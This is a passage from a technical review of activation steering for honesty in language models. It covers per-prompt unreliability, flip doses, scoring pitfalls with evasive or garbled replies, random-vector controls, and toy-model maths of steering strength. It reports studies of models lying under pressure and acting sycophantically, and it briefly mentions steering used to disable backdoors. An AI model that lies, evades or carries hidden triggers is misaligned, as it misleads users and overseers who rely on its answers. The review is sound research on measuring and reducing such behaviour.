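| Turns back | −2 | −3 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

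### Prompts that move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues also computed the slope for each prompt separately. They call a prompt anti-steerable if its slope is negative, meaning that the vector pushes the model away from the intended behaviour. In several of the 40 sets, almost half the prompts were anti-steerable. In sets that responded well overall, the slopes usually clustered around a single value, though with a wide spread. In sets that responded poorly, they often formed two clusters, sometimes with one below zero.

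Part of the explanation is trivial, because in some sets the slope depended heavily on whether the matching option was labelled A or B, or "Yes" or "No". Suppose a vector adds 0.5 per unit toward the behaviour and 1.5 per unit toward the letter A. The slope is 2.0 when the matching option is A and −1.0 when it is B. Half the prompts then move the wrong way, although the average slope is positive, at 0.5.

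Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters and the yes-or-no answers when they built the vectors, so balancing the examples is not enough to prevent the problem. Correcting a model's general preference for one letter would not help either, because that changes where the curve starts but not how steeply it rises. The favoured letter differed between sets, but models were generally easier to steer toward "Yes" than toward "No". An honesty vector with that bias could make a model less honest on a yes-or-no question whose honest answer is "No". In many sets, these biases explained less than half of the variation between prompts.

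Largely the same sets were easy or hard to steer in both models, even though the models differ in size, design and training. Steerability therefore seems to depend more on the behaviour, or on the questions used to test it, than on the model.

Tan and colleagues then added instructions to the test prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. The vectors usually still worked, but less well on average, and they transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the new instructions. This is a problem for honesty steering, which is most needed on prompts that change how a model behaves.

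### Predicting which behaviours respond reliably

In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (University of Tübingen), Braun (2025) looked for the causes of unreliability in the activations. Braun used the same Llama 2 model and 36 sets of questions from the same collection, building each vector from 250 pairs and testing it on 500 other prompts. Braun measured reliability mainly by the share of prompts on which a coefficient of 1 lowered the propensity.

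Moving the wrong way on Braun's measure differs slightly from having a negative slope. A prompt whose propensity peaks at a coefficient of 0.5 and drops below its starting level by 1 has moved the wrong way, although a smaller coefficient would have raised its propensity.

Two properties of the examples predicted both a larger average effect and a smaller share of prompts that steering shifted in the wrong direction. The first is directional agreement, which is how closely the activation differences of the pairs align with the steering vector, as measured by cosine similarity. The vector tends to be reliable when most of the differences point roughly the same way as it does, because it represents few of them well if they scatter.

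The other property is how cleanly the positive and negative examples separate along the vector. Braun measured this with the discriminability index,

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2),

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average positions of the two groups along the vector, and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. Two groups whose averages are 5 units apart have a d′ of 5 if each has a standard deviation of 1. With a standard deviation of 5, d′ is only 1 and the groups overlap heavily.

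Braun's measures differ from those of Bas and Novak, which may be why Braun's result appears to contradict their null result. A raw difference between averages does not reflect overlap, so it would be the same for the two cases in the last paragraph. Braun also measured the change that steering caused, which tests a vector better than the final trait score does.

Still, variation in steering strength may explain part of Braun's correlation with effect size. Sets that responded well tended to have larger activation differences. Differences that agree in direction also cancel less when averaged, so the resulting vector is longer and steers more strongly at a fixed coefficient of 1. The correlation with wrong-way prompts is harder to explain by steering strength, because a longer vector should magnify the change on each prompt without reversing it, at least at moderate strengths.

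Rewriting the training examples did not solve the problem. Braun compared seven formats, some with explicit instructions and some with five worked examples. The resulting vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but performed about equally well overall, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one format tended to be hard with the others. Braun concludes that a single straight direction is too simple an approximation for some behaviours. Braun also suggests, but does not test, that the strength needed may vary so much between prompts that no single coefficient suits them all.

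### How different flip doses produce a plateau

Suppose a model always gives its more probable answer, and each unit of dose adds a constant amount s to the log-odds of an honest answer on a given prompt. If the log-odds start at m₀, below zero, the answer turns honest at the dose

d = −m₀ / s.

A prompt's flip dose is the intervention strength at which the model's answer changes from dishonest to honest. A prompt that starts at −1 with s = 2 flips at 0.5, and one that starts at −5 with the same s flips at 2.5. If s is zero or negative, the prompt never flips. For any one prompt that flips, the dose-response curve is a single step.

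Take ten prompts that turn honest at doses of 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, 2.5 and never.

| Dose | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answers | 0% | 20% | 60% | 80% | 80% | 90% |

At a dose of 2.0, the log-odds of honesty on the nine prompts that respond are still rising as fast as they did at the start. Eight of those prompts have already flipped, and one has not yet reached its flip dose. An experimenter who stopped at this dose would see the gains shrink from 40 points to 20 to none, and might wrongly report that steering saturates at 80%.

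With only ten prompts, the flat stretch between 1.5 and 2.5 could easily be an accident of which prompts the experimenter chose. With hundreds of prompts, such a stretch would need a more systematic cause, such as a mix of easy and hard prompts with few in between. The 90% ceiling comes from the one prompt that never flips, so it remains at any intervention strength.

The rate of honest answers can level off below 100% when steering makes the model less honest on some prompts. If 70 out of 100 prompts gain 2 in log-odds of honesty per unit of dose and the other 30 lose 1, then at high doses the model is honest on the 70 and dishonest on the 30, and the rate stays at 70%. The average log-odds still rise by 1.1 per unit, so the propensity curve remains a straight line.

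If the model samples its answers at random instead of always giving the most probable one, each step becomes a smooth S-shaped curve. The average of many such curves with different midpoints climbs more gradually than any of them.

### Measured flip doses for refusal

In their study of refusal, Bodin and colleagues measured each prompt's flip dose. Besides the harmful requests described earlier, they tested harmless ones, adding the refusal vector to see at what dose the model would wrongly refuse. They counted a prompt as flipped at the lowest dose that produced a refusal in intact text. Each test had 100 prompts. The harmless prompts came from XSTest and OR-Bench, which contain requests that resemble harmful ones, such as "What is an execution?", and from Alpaca, which contains ordinary instructions, such as creating a recipe.

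With a vector built from all their datasets combined, the median flip dose on Tülu-3-8B was 1 for OR-Bench, 3 for XSTest and 5 for Alpaca, in the nominal units converted earlier. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the medians were 2, 4 and 6. Within each model, the same vector therefore needed a dose several times higher for some kinds of harmless prompt than for others.

The table shows the percentage of prompts that Tülu refused. The last row combines the three tests with equal weight.

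| Nominal dose | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench | 46 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| XSTest | 16 | 55 | 97 | 100 |
| Alpaca | 1 | 3 | 40 | 99 |
| Combined | 21 | 51 | 79 | 100 |

At a dose of 2, steering has had almost all of its effect on OR-Bench and very little of its effect on Alpaca. The combined curve hides this difference because it rises by 30, 28 and 21 points, which looks like a steady response. If prompts differ mainly in their starting point, the formula for d predicts that OR-Bench will respond at lower doses than Alpaca, since the unsteered model already refused nearly half of the OR-Bench prompts and almost none of the Alpaca prompts.

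Prompts within one test also differ in the dose at which the model starts refusing them. The unsteered model answered 84 of the 100 XSTest prompts. Assuming the model keeps refusing a prompt once it starts, 39 of the 84 turned to refusals by a dose of 2, another 42 between 2 and 4, and the last 3 between 4 and 6. The model started refusing the question about executions at a dose of 3 and produced broken, repetitive text at 7. For an OR-Bench question about marketing inferior products, the same changes came at 1.5 and 7.5.

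No single dose suited all the prompts. At a dose of 4, none of the replies to the harmless prompts had broken down, but Tülu still complied with most of the Alpaca prompts. At a dose of 6, it refused nearly everything, but 23% of the XSTest replies and 9% of the Alpaca replies had degenerated into repetition. Yet 99.7% of the harmless prompts that Tülu did not already refuse had at least one tested dose that produced an intact refusal. Choosing the dose separately for each prompt could therefore work much better than any fixed dose. The mirror rule of Herbster and colleagues is a step toward this because it steers more strongly on tokens that look more dishonest.

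The number of prompts that never flip depends on the vector. On Llama, the combined vector flipped 94% of the Alpaca prompts at some dose. A vector from the Do-Not-Answer dataset flipped 66%. A vector from the part of another dataset that Tülu's developers used in training flipped 44%, so the share of intact refusals with that vector could not have exceeded 44% at any tested dose. Some of the prompts that never flipped may have had a flip dose above the one at which the text collapsed, which the experiment could not detect.

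### What carries over to honesty

The arithmetic applies to any behaviour that is either present or absent in a reply. The rate of honest answers at a given dose is the share of prompts that have flipped by then, minus any that have flipped back. The flattening in Luikham's experiments may have occurred because the vector had already worked on most prompts and would never work on the rest. A prompt with a strong incentive to lie plausibly needs a larger dose than one with a weak incentive, just as it takes a larger dose to make the model refuse an ordinary instruction than a suspicious-sounding question.

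The refusal numbers do not carry over to honesty. A refusal is unusually easy to produce because one stock sentence can answer any request, whereas an honest reply has to contain a particular fact. The near-universal switch to refusals on harmless prompts therefore gives little reason to expect the same of honesty. Collapse also affects the two measurements differently. At a dose of 8, 76% of Tülu's XSTest replies had degenerated, but the judge still classed 99% as refusals because the model kept repeating its refusal. A model that broke down while admitting a mistake might never reach the admission.

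Honesty also comes in degrees. Glover's steered model, for instance, admitted its error rate but explained it away. Whether that prompt counts as flipped depends on the grader's threshold for honesty, so the flip dose depends partly on that threshold too. Log-odds scores avoid setting a threshold, but they require fixed answers to compare. Tan and colleagues and Braun found their anti-steerable prompts in tests of this kind. Such prompts could be much rarer in open-ended honesty tests, which have no option letters to favour, or just as common if other incidental features of the prompt have the same effect.

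## How scoring changes the measured curve

Several scoring choices can change the shape of a dose-response curve, including the grader's threshold and how to count replies that are neither truthful nor dishonest, such as refusals and gibberish. High doses produce more of these replies, so how they are counted matters most at the high end of the curve, where researchers look for a ceiling or a decline.

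In this constructed example, a model receives the same 100 requests to lie at four doses.

| Dose | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful answers | 20 | 45 | 50 | 15 |
| Lies | 75 | 35 | 10 | 0 |
| Refusals | 5 | 15 | 25 | 10 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 5 | 15 | 75 |
| Score A: truthful share of all replies | 20% | 45% | 50% | 15% |
| Score B: share of replies that are not lies | 25% | 65% | 90% | 100% |
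| Score C: truthful share of truths and lies | 21% | 56% | 83% | 100% |

Score A follows an inverted U that peaks at a dose of 2. Scores B and C rise all the way to 100%, so a researcher using either would choose a dose at which three quarters of the replies are gibberish.

### Gibberish on a lie scale

When Huan and colleagues switched off parts of the network, they scored its answers on a lie scale, with 9 for a convincing lie, 6 for a weaker lie, 3 for gibberish and 0 for the truth. Suppose a model gives 80 convincing lies and 20 truthful answers, for an average of 7.2. If a disturbance turns every lie into gibberish, the average drops to 2.4, although the model is no more truthful. A model that gave 73 truthful answers and 27 convincing lies would get almost the same average.

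Huan and colleagues checked for this by inspecting the replies behind their most extreme results. The replies were mostly 9s and 0s, and a separate plot confirmed that the model had switched to telling the truth.

The paper uses its lie scale for other experiments and does not define the "honesty rate" in its steering sweep. The rate was probably the percentage of truthful answers, because it reached 0% at a coefficient of −1. Subtracting the average lie score from 10 would have given a rate of 10%, not 0%, for a model that told only convincing lies. An appendix describes a different scale, from 1 for the truth to 10 for the best lie, but on that scale the rate would reach 0% only if every answer scored a 10. If the rate was the percentage of truthful answers, gibberish counted as wrong, so incoherence could not explain the rise from 20% to 60%.

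Automatic scoring can also miss truthful answers. In one of the experiments, the model reworded a true answer and the scorer marked it wrong. Steering often changes a model's wording, so a scorer that requires exact matches may underestimate honesty when steering is stronger.

### Evasive answers

MASK classifies each example as honest, a lie or neither. The last group includes evasive replies, such as "some people say", and examples on which the model's neutral answers show no stable belief. Ren and colleagues report the share of honest examples, P(honest), and the share of lies, P(lie). Their honesty score, 1 − P(lie), counts examples in the "neither" group as successes, while P(honest) does not.

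The honesty score and P(honest) can rank models in opposite ways. Llama-3.2-1B lied on 13.1% of examples and was honest on 13.9%, which gave it the best honesty score of all the models listed and the lowest P(honest).

The next table starts from a model that is honest on 25 of 100 examples, lies on 45 and does neither on 30, which is close to the unsteered results for Llama-3.3-70B. Steering then removes 30 of the lies.

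| | Unsteered | 30 lies become evasions | 30 lies become honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 25 | 25 | 55 |
| Lie | 45 | 15 | 15 |
| Neither | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| P(honest) | 25% | 25% | 55% |
| 1 − P(Lie) | 55% | 85% | 85% |

Two of the steering studies seem to have used different measures. Herbster and colleagues report an unsteered score of 53.6% for Llama-3.3-70B, close to the 55.1% that Ren and colleagues' figures give for 1 − P(Lie). Góral and colleagues' unsteered scores for one Llama and two Qwen models are within about three points of P(honest) and at least 28 points away from 1 − P(Lie). If the two studies did use these measures, Góral and colleagues' gains cannot come from evasions, but Herbster and colleagues' gain on MASK could include many evasions.

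Ren and colleagues also calculated scores without the examples on which a model had no belief. This removes the credit a model gets for ignorance but not the credit it gets for evasion. If a researcher also steers the model during the neutral questions, a damaging dose could make its answers inconsistent, and the model would then have no recorded belief to contradict. Recording beliefs from the unsteered model avoids this problem.

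In Herbster and colleagues' own scenarios, the judge gave partial credit for evasion. It scored active suppression of the truth from 15 to 29, non-committal avoidance from 45 to 59, and partial disclosure from 60 to 75. The mirror rule's average of 62 on Llama more likely combines many good disclosures with many failures than consists almost entirely of evasive replies, though either could produce it. If the reported error of 3.3 points is a standard error over the 112 replies, individual scores had a standard deviation of about 35, which is far too wide for mostly evasive replies.

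### Judge errors and repeated runs

Language-model judges make mistakes, and those mistakes can create a false ceiling. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand and found that their automated scoring agreed on 86.4%. Suppose a judge mislabels 14% of honest answers as lies and 14% of lies as honest. If the true rate of honest answers is h, the measured rate is

0.14 + 0.72h.

A perfectly honest model would score 86%, and the curve would appear to level off there. Real errors are unlikely to be this even, but any steady rate of mistaking honest answers for lies lowers the highest measurable score.

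Scoring a model over several runs can make a steady response to dose look like a sudden one. Ren and colleagues ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted the example as a lie if the model lied even once. This strict count is useful for safety, but it raised the share of lies for Llama-3.1-8B from 23.5% to 46.7%. The model from the first section starts at 10% honest, and its odds of honesty triple with each unit of dose. If its runs are independent, its chance of giving ten honest answers in a row stays below 1% up to a dose of 2, then climbs to 6%, 35% and 70% at doses of 3, 4 and 5.

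### Multiple choice and free text

Multiple-choice tests avoid judge errors because researchers can compare the probabilities of fixed options. They also detect changes in log-odds too small to change the model's answer. However, the model still assigns probabilities to the options when steering is too strong for it to write a coherent sentence, so the test produces a score even then.

In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to use steering on 16 models to switch off backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger. They warn that multiple-choice benchmarks may not show how badly steering has damaged a model's writing. Herbster and colleagues' results fit this warning. With the fixed coefficient, Llama still scored far above guessing on a multiple-choice exam but lost most comparisons of written answers.

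Answer length may explain part of the difference. If steering gives each token a 0.5% chance of derailing the text, a one-token answer has a 99.5% chance of avoiding this, but a 300-token answer has only a 22% chance.

A multiple-choice test can also understate a change in behaviour. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* describes a vector that made a model's open-ended answers less agreeable and more manipulative. On a multiple-choice personality test, the changes went in the same direction but were weaker. In a study of sycophancy, *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026), a user writing as the philosopher John Locke asked Gemma 2 27B to evaluate his views. Without steering, the model sided with him. With steering, it wrote that it "must respectfully disagree", but its choice between A and B stayed the same.

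In 2024, Pres and colleagues argued that tests of steering should resemble real use, with models writing open-ended text instead of choosing between fixed options. Herbster and colleagues later cited this work as evidence that common tests overestimate how well steering works.

### A sycophancy sweep with controls

Kelkar and colleagues' study is a good template for an honesty sweep, although it measures sycophancy rather than lying. They steered Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B away from sycophancy, using one vector made for that purpose and others made for general roles, such as a sceptic or a judge. Each of their 300 philosophy questions states the user's opinion and offers two answers, one of which matches that opinion. Every question appears twice, with the answers in opposite orders, because Gemma strongly favoured option A.

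Kelkar and colleagues chose each vector's coefficient on half of the questions and measured its effect on the other half. Without this split, chance alone can make the chosen coefficient look effective. If steering had no effect and each score had an independent standard error of 3 points, the best of eight coefficients would still appear to raise the score by about 4 points on average. The separation was incomplete because they repeated the split several times and used one coefficient across the repeats. As a result, they had used between 12% and 15% of the questions in each test half to choose the coefficient in another split.

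For comparison, they added ten random vectors of the same length at the same coefficient. The table shows how much the random vectors changed the log-odds of the sycophantic answer, and how much further the three main role vectors lowered them.

| Model | Random vectors, average | Random vectors, standard deviation | Role vectors, further drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | −0.15 | 0.15 | 2.5–3.8 standard deviations |
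| Qwen 3 32B | −0.76 | 0.91 | 1.0–1.7 standard deviations |

Steering had larger absolute effects on Qwen, but much of Qwen's improvement may come from its sensitivity to any perturbation of that size. Without the random vectors for comparison, Qwen would have looked like the more steerable model.

Ten random vectors are too few to support a strong conclusion from ranking alone. If a steering vector were no different from n random ones, it would still rank first with probability 1/(n + 1), which is 9% for ten vectors. Reducing this to 5% requires 19 random vectors.

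Kelkar and colleagues also tested every vector in both directions. This helps to separate a specific effect from damage, because damage tends to move a score the same way whether the vector is added or subtracted. It also revealed effects that testing one direction would have missed. Vectors for a scientist and a contrarian reduced sycophancy when added in Gemma, but when subtracted in Qwen.

A setting counted as degraded when the model gave the sycophantic answer about half the time and its log-odds were close to those under random vectors. Both conditions are necessary because a collapsed model can look less sycophantic. With the options swapped in half the prompts, a model that always picks A agrees with the user exactly half the time, which would look like a large improvement on Qwen's starting rate of 84%. The sceptic vector lowered Gemma's rate by 9.6 points, from 59.7% to about 50%.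 The rate alone would not be enough to distinguish this result from collapse, but the log-odds were well outside the range of the random vectors.

One weakness of the rule was that Kelkar and colleagues did not use it when choosing coefficients. For a pacifist role on Qwen, the procedure apparently selected a coefficient at which the model kept repeating "the truth that is the truth". Herbster and colleagues avoided this by ruling out settings that made the output too incoherent.

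Researchers also need to check coherence and read replies at every steering strength, not only the highest, because a model's behaviour at two strengths does not guarantee how it will behave at strengths between them. Hewitt (2026) shows this in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* with a single vector trained to steer a model toward four different tasks at four different strengths. A vector computed from honest and dishonest examples may never behave this way.

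Reducing agreement could also make a model contradict true statements. To check this, Kelkar and colleagues gave Qwen eight true claims and eight false ones, and with the sceptic and judge vectors it got all 16 right. With so few claims, though, the true error rate could still be as high as about 17%.

Researchers can use fewer questions if they test every steering strength on the same ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in honest answers from 50% to 55%, they need about 1,560 questions per strength if each strength gets different questions. If every strength gets the same questions, and steering changes 10% of the answers from dishonest to honest and 5% from honest to dishonest, about 470 are enough.

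### Controls in the main honesty studies

None of the three main honesty studies had all of these controls.

| Control | Huan and colleagues | Góral and colleagues | Herbster and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | None | None in main results | Not among stated baselines |
| Separate data for choosing the coefficient | Not applicable: they report the sweep itself | Partly: final scores include the tuning examples | Not for their own scenarios, but for later tests |
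| Both directions | Yes | Not in main results | Toward honesty only |
| Coherence score | None | None in main results | Yes |
| Questions per dose | Not stated | All of MASK for final scores | 112 |

Góral and colleagues include a "random" condition that spreads the honesty vector randomly across layers, so it tests which layers to steer but not whether the vector's direction matters.

Herbster and colleagues appear to have chosen their settings on the same 112 scenarios used for their reported scores. With hundreds of combinations of layer and coefficient available, this could inflate the scores by several points, which is small compared with the gains of 38 to 53 points on Llama. They then used those settings on MASK and other tests, which avoids this problem.

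The lack of a comparison with random vectors matters more for the MASK result than for the paper's own scenarios. Steering with a random vector is unlikely to make a model disclose a specific mistake in fluent text, but it could plausibly make the model vague, which would raise 1 − P(Lie). Reporting P(honest) as well, and repeating the test with random vectors, would show how much of the gain comes from honest statements.

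Of the honesty studies covered so far, Luikham's came closest to the full set of controls. It included six random vectors, steering in both directions, measures of coherence and perplexity, and manual ratings. Ranking the honesty vector against only six random ones is weak evidence, but the best honesty vector reduced fabrication far more than any of them did.

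## Mathematical models of the response

Measuring honesty at several steering strengths cannot show why the response curve has its shape or how it continues beyond the highest strength tested. A few researchers have tried to derive the response from a simplified description of the network. The most detailed attempt is *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, in which Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau prove how individual words, whole concepts and general prediction respond as the steering coefficient grows.

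### A network in which concepts are sets of words

The proofs concern a toy language model. Its vocabulary divides into non-overlapping concepts, such as lowercase, uppercase and Greek letters, and each context contains tokens from only one concept. A token has one probability after any context of its own concept and a lower one after any other context. The network stores a list of activations for each context and multiplies it by a single matrix to get logits. It has no attention, later layers or normalisation, and has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely match a definite set of tokens.

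The steering vector is the difference of means between contexts that belong to the target concept and contexts that do not. Since the rest of the network is linear, adding α times this vector adds αM to each token's logit, where M is a fixed number that depends on the token. A token's M is its average log-probability after the target contexts minus its average after the other contexts. M is positive for every token in the target concept and zero or negative for every other token.

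A model converts logits to probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the total. If a token's unsteered probability is p, its steered probability is

p(α) = p·exp(αM) / Σ p·exp(αM),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. All the results about the toy network follow from this formula.

### Why most tokens rise and then fall

Suppose a model is about to report on a software test that crashed, and only three tokens can come next. "Passed" is dishonest, while "crashed" and "failed" are both honest. At a coefficient of 1, the formula multiplies their probabilities by 0.37, 2.72 and 7.39 respectively, which gives 0.294, 0.408 and 0.369. Dividing each result by their total, 1.071, gives the probabilities in the second column of the table.

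| Coefficient | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Passed" (M = −1) | 80% | 27% | 3% | 0.2% |
| "Crashed" (M = 1) | 15% | 38% | 28% | 13% |
| "Failed" (M = 2) | 5% | 34% | 69% | 87% |
| Average M | −0.55 | 0.80 | 1.64 | 1.87 |

The probability of "crashed" rises and then falls as the coefficient increases, even though the vector favours the word. A token gains probability as long as its M is above the average M, weighted by the current probabilities. Steering moves probability toward tokens with a high M, so this average keeps rising. It passes 1, the M of "crashed", at a coefficient of about 1.16, where the word's probability peaks at 39%. Only the tokens with the highest and lowest M move in one direction throughout, the first rising and the second falling. Tokens outside the target concept have a lower M than those inside it, so they peak earlier.

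If the scoring accepted only the word "crashed", the results would form an inverted U as the intervention gets stronger, even though the chance of an honest word keeps rising.

### The S-shaped curve for a whole concept

The two honest tokens together have a probability of 20%, 73%, 97% and 99.8% at the four coefficients. For any concept, Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive a total probability equivalent to

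P(α) = ½ [1 + tanh((r + ν(α)) / 2)].

Here r is the concept's log-odds without steering, and ν(α) is the amount steering adds to them. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, and the formula is the logistic curve in another notation.

The formula alone doesn't determine the shape of the curve, because any probability is a logistic function of its own log-odds. The shape depends on how ν grows with the coefficient. The slope of ν at any coefficient is the average M of the tokens inside the concept minus the average M of those outside. In the example, successive units of the coefficient add 2.4, 2.6 and 2.8 to the log-odds of an honest word, and these increments approach a limit of 3. If a model had only two possible answers, the slope would be constant and the curve would be exactly logistic, like the one fitted earlier to the sweep on models told to lie. With more tokens,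 the curve can be steeper on one side than on the other.

In the toy network, the slope of ν for the target concept never falls below the smallest M among the concept's tokens. The concept's probability therefore approaches 100% from any starting point, and it never levels off below 100% or rises and then falls. If experimenters observe either pattern, the cause must be something the toy network leaves out, such as later layers, normalisation or the scoring.

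Most other concepts lose probability. If a concept contains neither the highest-M nor the lowest-M token, its probability returns to the unsteered value according to the paper's text, but falls to zero according to the paper's formula.

### The cost to general prediction

Steering also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. The usual measure is cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Perplexity is its exponential. In the toy network, a small coefficient raises cross-entropy by approximately

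½Vα²,

where V is the variance of M over the likely next tokens, averaged over contexts. There is no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained network is already at its minimum, where the slope is zero.

In the three-token example, V is 0.85. The exact rise in cross-entropy is 0.0045 at a coefficient of 0.1 and 0.019 at 0.2, so doubling the coefficient roughly quadruples the rise. The log-odds of an honest word increase almost in proportion to the coefficient. Halving a small coefficient therefore removes about half of the gain in log-odds and about three quarters of the rise in cross-entropy.

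Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily degrades overall performance. This is true of a perfectly trained network, averaged over its training text. Real models don't exactly minimize their training loss, so a small shift could slightly improve their predictions.

Luikham measured perplexity with the vector that worked best against fabrication, which allows a rough check of the quadratic rule on an honesty vector. Based on these perplexities, cross-entropy rose by 0.42 at a coefficient of 1 and by 1.06 at 1.5, which is 2.5 times as much. A quadratic rule predicts a ratio of 2.25 and a linear rule predicts 1.5, so the quadratic rule fits better, although there are only two points and neither coefficient is small.

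### Very large coefficients in a real transformer

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as the steering strength α grows, a real transformer's logits approach fixed values that depend on the steering vector v but not on the prompt. The transformer normalises its activations before each layer's computation, so each later layer can add only a limited amount to the residual stream, however large the shift αv. Eventually αv outweighs everything else in the stream, and the normalisation before the logits removes its size and keeps its direction. The proof assumes that the experimenter steers every token position.

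Whether an answer is honest depends on the question, so no honesty vector can keep the rate of honest answers high at every coefficient on a varied set of questions. If "yes" is the honest answer to half of the questions and "no" is the honest answer to the other half, a model that ignores the prompt will answer honestly half the time.

Bigelow and colleagues saw this pattern in their persona experiments. The matching answer was "yes" for half of their statements and "no" for the other half. At very large coefficients, the share of matching answers approached 50%, even after many examples in the prompt. They suggest that such steering pushes activations outside the region where the model's beliefs are defined. Output that no longer depended on the prompt would also give a share near 50%.

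The proof guarantees that steering eventually fails on such questions as the coefficient grows, but it does not establish how large the coefficient must be before the prompt stops affecting the output, or where the peak lies.

### Earlier measured curves

Researchers had measured both the S-shaped response and the quadratic degradation before anyone derived them. In *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024) steered four 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models toward truthfulness, humour, creativity and other qualities. They tried 31 steering coefficients on 64 prompts. The change in how often a quality appeared was roughly proportional to the coefficient at first. They modelled this change with a tanh curve because the frequency cannot rise further once the quality is always present. The logarithm of perplexity grew with the square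 of the coefficient.

After adding the steering vector, von Rütte and colleagues rescale the activations to their original length, so a larger coefficient turns the activations toward the vector without making them longer. This rescaling could cause some levelling off.

One way to score a steering setting is to divide its effect by the factor by which it increases perplexity. This score can peak while the effect is still rising. For example, if the effect is tanh(α), where α is the steering coefficient, and perplexity grows by a factor of exp(0.1α²), the score is 0.69 at α = 1, 0.72 at 1.5, 0.65 at 2 and 0.40 at 3.

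Truthfulness was among the easier qualities to steer. With the best settings, the base Mistral model answered truthfully 22% of the time when steered against truthfulness and 78% when steered toward it. The other three models reached 66% to 75%. Von Rütte and colleagues report only coefficients that kept perplexity below 10, so these figures are not upper limits. They also used judges trained on TruthfulQA data, so the figures describe factual accuracy, not honesty.

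### Tests on eleven models and twelve concepts

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to a Qwen 3 model with 8 billion. Their twelve concepts included joy, evil, medicine, sycophancy and lying. For each concept, they had Gemma 3 12B write 500 texts displaying it. They compared these with texts displaying the opposite, or with texts the model to be steered had produced from an empty prompt.

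The results agreed well with the predictions about tokens and cross-entropy. Of the eight most probable next tokens at a coefficient of 200, most had reached their highest probability at a lower coefficient, and a few had risen in probability throughout. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy followed a U-shape around zero in every model and levelled off at large coefficients, as expected once the output stops depending on the prompt. Because of this levelling off, the quadratic rule holds only for small coefficients, which von Rütte and colleagues had not made clear.

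The S-shaped curve for concepts was less reliable. At each coefficient, the researchers sampled 32 replies to each of 12 prompts, and Gemma 3 12B judged whether the concept was present. They describe the prediction as "more often true than false" in their additional tests. It failed in several ways:

- Steering an early layer gave erratic curves, and Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models.
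- At some coefficients, the most probable next token was a hyphen or a full stop, and the replies degenerated.
- Harder concepts gave less regular curves. The researchers name lying as an example and contrast it with joy.
- The curve for evil in Gemma 3 1B rose early, dipped and rose again. The early rise came from replies with words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge wrongly counted as evil. A more precise instruction to the judge removed most of it.

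The judge's standard also favoured a curve that keeps rising. The judge counted a concept as present if the reply contained any related word, even if it made no sense. A reply that repeated "happiness" endlessly would count as joyful. The test therefore could not detect the decline that Bas and Novak saw at high coefficients, and its S-shaped curves do not show that the text stayed usable.

### A two-step rule for choosing the coefficient

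Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive a practical procedure from these results. The first step is to find the largest coefficient the model tolerates before it clearly degenerates, meaning that a few tokens take nearly all the probability or the output hardly depends on the prompt. The second step is to search below that coefficient for the one that makes the concept most frequent while keeping the loss of quality under a set limit, such as a maximum rise in cross-entropy.

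The second step closely resembles the method of Herbster and colleagues, who chose the most honest setting that kept at least 90% of coherence. The first step is the more useful addition for honesty because it takes little compute and doesn't require a judge. An experimenter can give the model a few unrelated prompts, raise the coefficient and note the value at which the next-token probabilities start to look alike across prompts.

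The theory supplies neither the limit nor the budget, so the experimenter still has to measure the limit and choose the budget. A budget based on cross-entropy might also miss the damage to written answers that Herbster and colleagues' coherence score missed. Tokens peak at different coefficients in different contexts, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues see this as a reason to adapt the coefficient to the prompt.

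### Steering as a change in belief

Bigelow and colleagues base their account on the model's beliefs rather than its vocabulary. They propose that a language model infers from its prompt which concept applies, for example whether it is playing a psychopath or its usual self. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of a concept are the sum of a prior, which is how strongly the model favours the concept before any evidence, and a term for the evidence in the prompt. Steering changes the prior, and examples in the prompt add evidence.

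The steering term follows from an assumption about activations. If the activations are a sum of nearly perpendicular concept directions, and a linear classifier can read a concept's log-odds from them, then adding α times the concept's direction raises the log-odds by a fixed amount per unit of α. With N examples of the concept in the prompt, the complete formula is

log-odds = b + aα + γN^(1−δ).

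Here b is the starting point, a is the effect of one unit of the coefficient, and γ is the strength of the evidence. The exponent δ makes each additional example count less than the one before.

Bigelow and colleagues fitted these four numbers separately for each model and persona, using 29 coefficients and 25 prompt lengths from 0 to 128 examples. To test the formula, they left out about three neighbouring coefficients at a time and predicted the missing results. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. The formula also predicted how many examples were needed to make the persona more likely than not, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 in the three smaller models.

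These fits are impressive for four parameters, but a high correlation is easy to get here. With many examples in the prompt, most probabilities are near 100% at any coefficient, and most of the left-out coefficients lie between measured ones. The fit was weaker, at 0.87, for personas that the model already tended to adopt. In phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

The formula also describes averages over 100 random prompts, not individual ones. In the formula, a unit of steering adds the same amount to the log-odds on every prompt, but Tan and colleagues found that the slope varied widely across prompts and was sometimes negative.

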